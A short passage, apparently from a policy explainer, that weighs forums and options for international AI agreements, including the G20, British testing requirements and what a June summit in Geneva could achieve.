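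Støre favours the G7 and G20 because they are more focused than the UN, DCNews reports. The G20 also includes both the United States and China, so a compact could reach the governments that matter most. But it works by consensus, and its political declarations are not legally binding. Any text the Trump administration accepted would probably resemble the White House accord more than the AI Act. Britain would have more influence if it first required domestic developers and foreign suppliers to undergo tests, since other governments could then copy a working law.

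The Geneva summit in June comes too early for a finished treaty. Governments could use it to announce that they have ratified the AI convention. Switzerland may not be able to do so, because its government planned to finish a draft law for consultation only by the end of 2026. Governments could also give negotiators a mandate with a deadline, or agree that several institutes will accept one another's results for one kind of test, such as cyberattacks. A general declaration would be easier to sign, but earlier summits have already produced several, and the United States and the United Kingdom refused to sign the one in Paris in February 2025.
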